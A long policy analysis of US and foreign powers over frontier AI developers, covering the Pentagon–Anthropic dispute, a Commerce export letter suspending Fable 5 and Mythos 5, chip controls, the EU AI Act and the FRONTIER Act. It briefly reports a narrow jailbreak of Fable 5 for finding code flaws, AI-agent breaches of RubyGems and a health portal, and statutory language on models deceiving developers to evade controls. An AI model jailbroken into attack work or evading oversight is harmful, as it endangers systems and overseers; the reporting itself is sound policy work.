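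President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun to compel these reports. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule. Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law about emergency supplies to monitor a commercial industry.

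Hegseth was threatening to use the Act to obtain a product on the Pentagon's terms. An order for priority delivery of Claude Gov would have been easiest to defend, because Anthropic already sold it. An order to remove the two contractual limits would have been harder to defend. Commerce's regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the limits were such terms. The Pentagon could have replied that they weren't regular terms, because Anthropic had already rewritten its policy for military customers. Commerce can also direct a supplier to accept an order despite this exception.

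The government would have found it even harder to force Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. The regulations also normally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic would probably have claimed that the government was compelling its speech.

A demand for access to test a model would rest on different powers. Title VII covers reports and the inspection of records and property, so an order to hand over existing test results would resemble Biden's reporting requirement. It is much less clear whether officials could "inspect" a model by running their own tests on it for weeks. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide how far the Act reaches.

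### Purchasing as a substitute for law

Buying power appeals to officials because it is quick and needs no new statute. Hegseth, for example, gave Anthropic a three-day deadline. But purchasing can replace law only if the developer cares about losing the sale and the contract terms improve security. The buyer also shouldn't have its own interest in weaker limits.

Anthropic depends little on government revenue. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the full $200 million value of its Pentagon agreement in about 26 hours. Google, OpenAI and xAI received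 Pentagon agreements with the same ceiling in 2025. The sum is trivial for Google, whose parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and also launches government satellites, has more to lose, and told investors that its relationships with US agencies were critical to its business.

The government's pressure on Anthropic came mostly from its power to stop other companies from buying Anthropic's products, which is closer to regulation than to procurement. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic has a reason to estimate high because it is suing over these losses, but one partner did replace Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

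Even so, the Pentagon didn't get the terms it wanted. In November Michael was still complaining about Anthropic's restrictions, and the company had just raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin had blocked the wider boycott within a month, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out against it.

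The dispute may have more effect on other developers. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warned that companies would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any that the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The designation power is meant to protect national security, so discouraging safeguards would work against its purpose.

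Accreditation and testing before deployment make it harder for spies to steal data or tamper with a system. An "all lawful uses" clause settles who decides how the military may use a model. That matters for military effectiveness, but it doesn't make theft or tampering harder and has little to do with what hostile users could do with the model. The Pentagon also had its own interest in the clause, since it was the only party to the contract that Anthropic's limits restrained. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on wider use of frontier models in the security agencies strengthens this interest, and agencies that follow the memorandum lose more when they exclude a leading supplier.

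These tools are also partly slower than they seem. Nearly nine months after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court, and contractors that had built Claude into their services still faced legal risk and disruption. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposed a statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, partly because of the June export order against Anthropic. Such an agency could replace some of the improvised pressure on developers, but it wouldn't settle what the military may do with their models. If the Pentagon accepts only "all lawful uses", the law is the only limit left, and Amodei complained that surveillance law is out of date. Congress could change that law for every vendor and for the Pentagon itself, whereas the Pentagon can avoid one company's contractual limits by buying from a competitor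 that doesn't ask for any.

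## Export controls on models and chips

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, shortly after his department had used its export powers against Anthropic. An export control usually requires a company to apply for a licence, which officials can refuse, before it sends a certain item to a certain country or customer. Outright bans are rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations. Some rules depend on the item and others on who will use it and for what, so an ordinary machine part may need a licence if it is going to a missile factory. Courts can fine a wilful violator up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years.

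Congress and BIS designed the system for goods, blueprints and software that move from one place to another. With AI, officials could try to control four different things:

| Object of control | What the foreign user or company gets | Fit with the existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware that can train or run any model | Good, because someone ships a physical product |
| Model weights | A complete copy of the model | Fairly good, because a file of technical data changes hands |
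| Hosted access | Answers to questions, while the weights stay on the provider's servers | Poor |
| Individual outputs | One piece of information, such as working attack code | Depends on what the answer contains |

Before June 2026, BIS had applied export controls on AI almost entirely to chips.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS usually creates a new control by publishing a regulation, but it can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that the company needs a licence from then on. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and has often published a wider rule later.

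Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours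 it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. The letter is sometimes inaccurately described as a partial licence. It allowed Anthropic to give the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, and that Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, or 19 counting both 12 June and 30 June.

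The government's account of why it acted comes mainly from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

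Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as much less serious, essentially a request that Fable read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. The US government, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

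A technical test could settle much of this disagreement by showing whether the flaws were new, whether Fable wrote working attack code and whether older models could do the same. But Lutnick's letter gave no details, and Anthropic's statement describes the demonstration without reproducing it. Anthropic said only that it believed the report it had reviewed was the basis for the order, so the two sides may have been discussing different evidence. The administration is the only source for the claim that Anthropic refused to act, and the company's statement doesn't address it. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns by 26 June. The quick reversal fits either account, since officials might have relented because Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or because they realised the flaw was trivial.

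Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was still fighting its supply-chain-risk designation in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. This is a reason for suspicion, but two weeks later officials used a request to restrain OpenAI. If Sacks is right, Anthropic also received a request before the order.

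The decision went through little internal review. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

### The legal case for controlling access

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

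The government can apply these provisions to a customer who types a question into Fable only if the model is controlled technology, a prompt and its reply release that technology, and a release to a foreign person counts as an export.

The claim that the model is controlled technology is easiest to defend for its weights. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Whoever obtains the weights has the whole model, and an is-informed letter under section 744.22 can cover any item subject to the regulations, even one BIS has never put on its control list. But Lutnick named the models, not their weights, which Mayer Brown says Commerce had never done. He also didn't say which other items the models were required for.

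In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to export these weights to any country unless an exception applied, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explained. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS formally removed the entry only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the rescission. The entry was still on the control list, unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but it would not have helped him much because ordinary customers never receive the weights.

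Anthropic might have replied that the regulations exempt published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this defense plausible, since people all over the world were using the models. However, the exemption seems better suited to open-weight models, because Anthropic had made Fable's answers widely available without ever distributing the model itself.

The claim that a reply *releases* the model is the weakest premise. Under a 2016 BIS rule, a release has to reveal the technology, and theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, design or source code. BIS had also told cloud companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely did not count as exporting it, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website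 in June 2026.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from its models this way, so access can leak something valuable. But the regulations already favour the exporter where ordinary software poses a similar risk. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States does not count as an export. A few chatbot answers reveal much less about the model, so it would be odd to treat them as an export.

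A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which it would have had less reason to do if it already had this power. Courts are usually cautious about interpreting an old statute in light of a bill that hasn't become law, but here the agency's request and its three advisory opinions both suggest that the existing statute doesn't give it this power.

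The last premise, that release to a foreign person is an export, has much firmer support. Under section 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French colleague on a work visa, the code legally counts as exported to France. The rule doesn't apply to a colleague with a green card, because permanent residents are not foreign persons. A control on weights could therefore restrict foreign employees at Anthropic who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein pointed out that these might be some of the people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

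Lutnick's letter also has a mismatch between the deemed-export rule and section 744.22. Under the rule, releasing technology to a Canadian counts as an export to Canada, but section 744.22 is about military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepted that there was some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services might use these models, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis. Section 4817 doesn't have the same geographical limit, but its controls apply to technologies identified through an interagency process. Kessler's admission that no other agency had reviewed the letter is therefore awkward for the government.

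### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, which avoids the problem of release. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyber attack. If Fable wrote a missing piece of such a tool for a user in Moscow, the answer itself could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to the user.

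This theory covers some answers but not most. A reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula isn't needed for any controlled item. To justify blocking every reply to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter didn't mention outputs or name any items they might help to build. The theory would also apply to any rival model that could give the same answers, and to a cyber-security consultant who emailed those answers to a foreigner.

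Sanctions law would not have solved the problem either. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a court might decide that these include a chatbot's answers.

Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights, an arguable case for controlling particular outputs, and a poor case for controlling all foreign use of the models.

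No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had used Fable 5, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive struck down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and that the models' outputs were protected informational materials. The suit would have faced an extra obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after the government rescinded the directive. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore set no precedent, and Commerce could still send another developer a similar letter.

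### Selling chips to China

Chip controls are meant to stop a company in Beijing from training its own model, which a letter to Anthropic can't do, or at least to make the training slower and more expensive. The best chips for training come from a few companies, above all Nvidia, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file of weights.

The United States loosened its policy on selling these chips to China before tightening it. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The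 rule's text on the Federal Register site requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

By 11 May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

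To see how much computing power this is, recall that 25,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at half their peak speed perform about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s, then over the same 90 days they could perform:

(880,000 ÷ 25,000) × 9.6 × 10^25 ≈ 3.4 × 10^27 operations

The approved chips would be enough for about 35 such training runs at once, but none had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals show what the administration was willing to allow, but they are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers have.

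### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent the advanced chips they weren't able to buy. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of these chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule didn't say whether renting out their computing power counted. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, and Chinese customers used them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this appeared legal, at least as BIS enforced the rules at the time.

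An interim rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026, in force since 19 November, targets this practice. It measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 or H200:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or another listed country. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

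The limit is low for training. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 310 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, and more than eight years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several sites. But BIS adds together data centres that share workloads, which these sites would have to do to train a single model.

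BIS expects chip sellers to obtain the data centre's own checks on who is renting the chips and who owns those companies. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre can also need authorisation for chips it already has if it begins renting them to a covered company above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already supply "significant" computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

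BIS made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. It also added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the chips will be used. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. A further requirement covers the United Arab Emirates.

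The rule's text doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in a data centre in Virginia, because the chip has never been exported.

The new rule also raises some of the same legal doubts as the letter to Anthropic. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act authorises every part of the rule without the Remote Access Security Act. The rule still has a better legal basis than the letter did. Shipping a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has long set conditions on how buyers use what they receive. The case for BIS's authority is weaker when the chip stays in its rack and only the customer changes, which BIS calls a "transfer (in-country)". BIS also gave itself a new power to send is-informed letters about chips bound for such data centres, so it can again impose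 requirements on individual companies.

### The year-end defence bill

Congress may soon put tighter chip controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version contains three such measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict exports of the most advanced chips and give Congress a role in licensing. The version a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January set two chip performance thresholds. Exporters would need a licence above the lower threshold and could not sell to countries of concern at all above the higher one. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that under the bill as introduced, Commerce would have to notify Congress at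 least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them with a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents of a sale the White House supports would need two-thirds of both chambers. The notice might still matter because Congress would learn about approvals before the chips left the country, whereas Representative Brian Mast released the H200 records six months after the approvals they describe.

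The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate or otherwise track exported chips. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia then announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its chip-location software, which weakens that objection. The MATCH Act would have the United States negotiate with allies over their sales of chipmaking machines to China, then apply American controls to foreign suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands.

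The final text was not yet public in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three in the final package. The same people said the bills had changed little. One change would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, which an earlier draft had banned.

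It is unclear how long the AI OVERWATCH Act's chip ban would last. Eastland says the Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and Trump has to sign it.

Nvidia and AMD have lobbied against parts of the bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, they argue that broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster and shut American companies out of a large market. Both companies have a commercial interest, but the first point is serious, since a Chinese developer with good domestic chips would no longer need anything that BIS can license. Their argument is weaker against the Chip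 Security Act, which deals with chips that buyers divert to places where Nvidia isn't allowed to sell them.

### What each kind of control can reach

Chip controls can slow down developers that ignore American officials. A Chinese company has no reason to submit its models to CAISI, but it may still want Nvidia's chips. The controls apply before the company has a model to test, and they work even when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

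Chip export controls do very little to limit the use of models that already exist, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At one byte per weight, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 400 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H200s has more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory. A criminal group that has downloaded an open-weight model of that size could run it on those eight chips, far fewer than the 758 in the November rule. Someone who uses an American hosted model from abroad needs no advanced chips of their own.

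A control on hosted access can cut off a user within hours, as the order to Anthropic did. It can target one dangerous model without restricting the rest of the market. But it applies only to companies subject to American law and does nothing about open-weight models. Defenders also lose access to the model until officials exempt them, which took two weeks in June.

The two kinds of control can also work against each other. In May, Commerce Department records showed approvals for nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. In June, the department ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign users, including Canadians who wanted to use Fable for tasks such as debugging. Officials could argue that a jailbroken model was a more immediate danger than the chips. But if China was the main concern, the chips mattered more, because they can train new models for years, while the order lasted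 less than three weeks.

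## Duties set by law

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export letter took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks without a published explanation, a hearing or an end date. A statute can set rules for all three in advance, and it can create duties that American officials can't impose today. In *Kicking the Tires*, published a month before Trump signed his June order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make developers submit their models for vetting. If they are right, compulsory testing before release would need an act of Congress.

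### From disclosure to recall

Legislators have six main tools. The table starts with the one that leaves a developer the most freedom.

| Tool | What the regulator learns | When it can act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the developer reports about its models and precautions | After publication, if a statement is missing or false | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| Incident reporting | What has already gone wrong | Hours or days after the developer notices | Hurried investigations and bad publicity |
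| Independent audit | Whether the developer follows its safety plan, and sometimes whether the plan is any good | Usually once or twice a year | Auditors' fees and access to confidential material |
| Inspection | Whatever the government's own staff find | At any time | Scarce public experts and a risk of leaks |
| Release licence | Whatever the applicant has to prove | Before release | Delay for every covered model, including harmless ones |
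| Recall | Little that is new, so it relies on the other tools | After release | Lost sales and disruption for customers |

Disclosure places little burden on developers, and it gives a court or the FTC a specific statement to compare with the facts. But the regulator sees only what the developer looked for. Incident reports can reveal information the developer would rather keep quiet, but only if the developer notices the incident and recognises that the law covers it.

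The value of an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. Suppose a developer's safety plan promises one test for biological risk, and almost any model would pass it. An auditor who checks only for compliance with the plan will report that the developer ran the test, while one who checks whether the plan is adequate may report that passing the test is weak evidence of safety.

Inspectors can check a company throughout the year instead of waiting for an annual audit. The US agency that supervises national banks keeps examiners on site at the largest ones, where they can ask why a report changed between drafts. ARI (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners check each frontier developer against binding federal standards. Accredited private verifiers would assist them only once the market for verification was robust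 enough to resist capture. Staffing would be difficult. If one examiner cost $400,000 a year in pay and support, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 25.

When officials are slow or unsure, a licence requirement normally keeps a model off the market until they approve it, and the delay hurts the developer and its customers. A recall power leaves the model on the market until officials have enough evidence to act, and the model may harm people in the meantime.

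### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses most of these tools but doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models. Its rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models information about them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties.

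Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, a category that mostly depends on training compute. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyber attack.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into procedures. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, while others have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

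That chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and by the time of release they normally send the AI Office a report explaining why the model stays within that limit. They generally also have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report on an incident, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

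The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If its scientific panel warns that a model can break into power companies, the Commission can demand documents from the provider and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to give the testers access to the model, which may include its source code. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and can also make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider instead.

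A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Google's parent company, 3% of 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion.

One weakness of the Act is that its duty to report serious incidents may not cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems but does no lasting damage. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI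 also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be partly to blame.

The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches supports a broader reading, but the Code can't amend the Act. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines, so a company that was unsure whether it had to report had little reason to volunteer an embarrassing account. It can now be fined for ignoring the duty, but only for incidents that the definition covers. LawAI recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

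The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves member states responsible for their own national security. The European Commission can therefore act against a commercial model that could help attackers shut down a power grid, but it can't use the Act to supervise a system that a national intelligence agency uses only for spying. The Act still covers a chatbot sold to the public even if an army also buys it.

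### Britain and China

Britain has no statute for frontier models. In July 2024 the new government promised to seek legislation for companies that develop the most powerful ones, but UK AISI still tests models by agreement with their developers. Other regulators apply existing laws, such as those on privacy, medical devices and online safety. Ministers can also block some purchases of British AI companies under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but the Act doesn't let them stop an American developer from releasing a model. Under this arrangement, officials have gained detailed technical knowledge but can't order a model's recall if UK AISI finds something alarming.

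China comes closer to licensing. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system and had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

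For the assessment, a technical standard issued in 2024 requires a company to have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The company needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second set prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. But the forbidden content includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and calls to overthrow the state, so a high score wouldn't show that the model can't break into a network.

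The Interim Measures also don't apply to models that a company develops without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so they appear to leave out a model that a developer uses only in-house or offers only to foreigners. China's experience shows that a state can register hundreds of AI services without halting the industry. It is much weaker evidence on whether a licence can prevent a national-security disaster, because the tests mostly cover other things.

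### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Private verification organisations, certified by CAISI, would audit them twice a year. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws.

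As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsors split most of it into 11 bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. The sponsors introduced the safety rules separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill whose duties increase with the developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security of critical safety incidents. These include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, developers would have 72 hours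 to report an incident. A large developer would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government.

The annual auditor would certify only that a developer follows its chosen framework, while the IVO would judge whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be poorly protected. It has a defence if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed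 to make. This defence gives an IVO good reason to report faults to the company that hires it, although it might also protect itself by listing every conceivable fault.

The IVO would judge the adequacy of precautions by a loose standard. The bill defines them as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $30 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. Read literally, the definition accepts this model as it is, even if a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk and so avert $5 billion in expected damage. The Under Secretary could perhaps correct this through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the bill leaves to later regulations.

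Those regulations would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in that year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9).

The bill's emergency power most resembles a recall. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The harm would have to include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary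 would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain Anthropic's technology. A future secretary could make the same argument and claim that the limit didn't apply. To prevent that, Congress would also have to amend the export statute.

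Defying an emergency order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer earning $20 million a day from the model could pay the maximum penalty for one continuing violation and still keep $10 million a day. The bill therefore relies on its criminal penalties for wilful violations to deter rich companies.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic has proposed a weaker emergency power to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by the commerce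 secretary, but the government would lose time in a real emergency unless the judge ruled very quickly.

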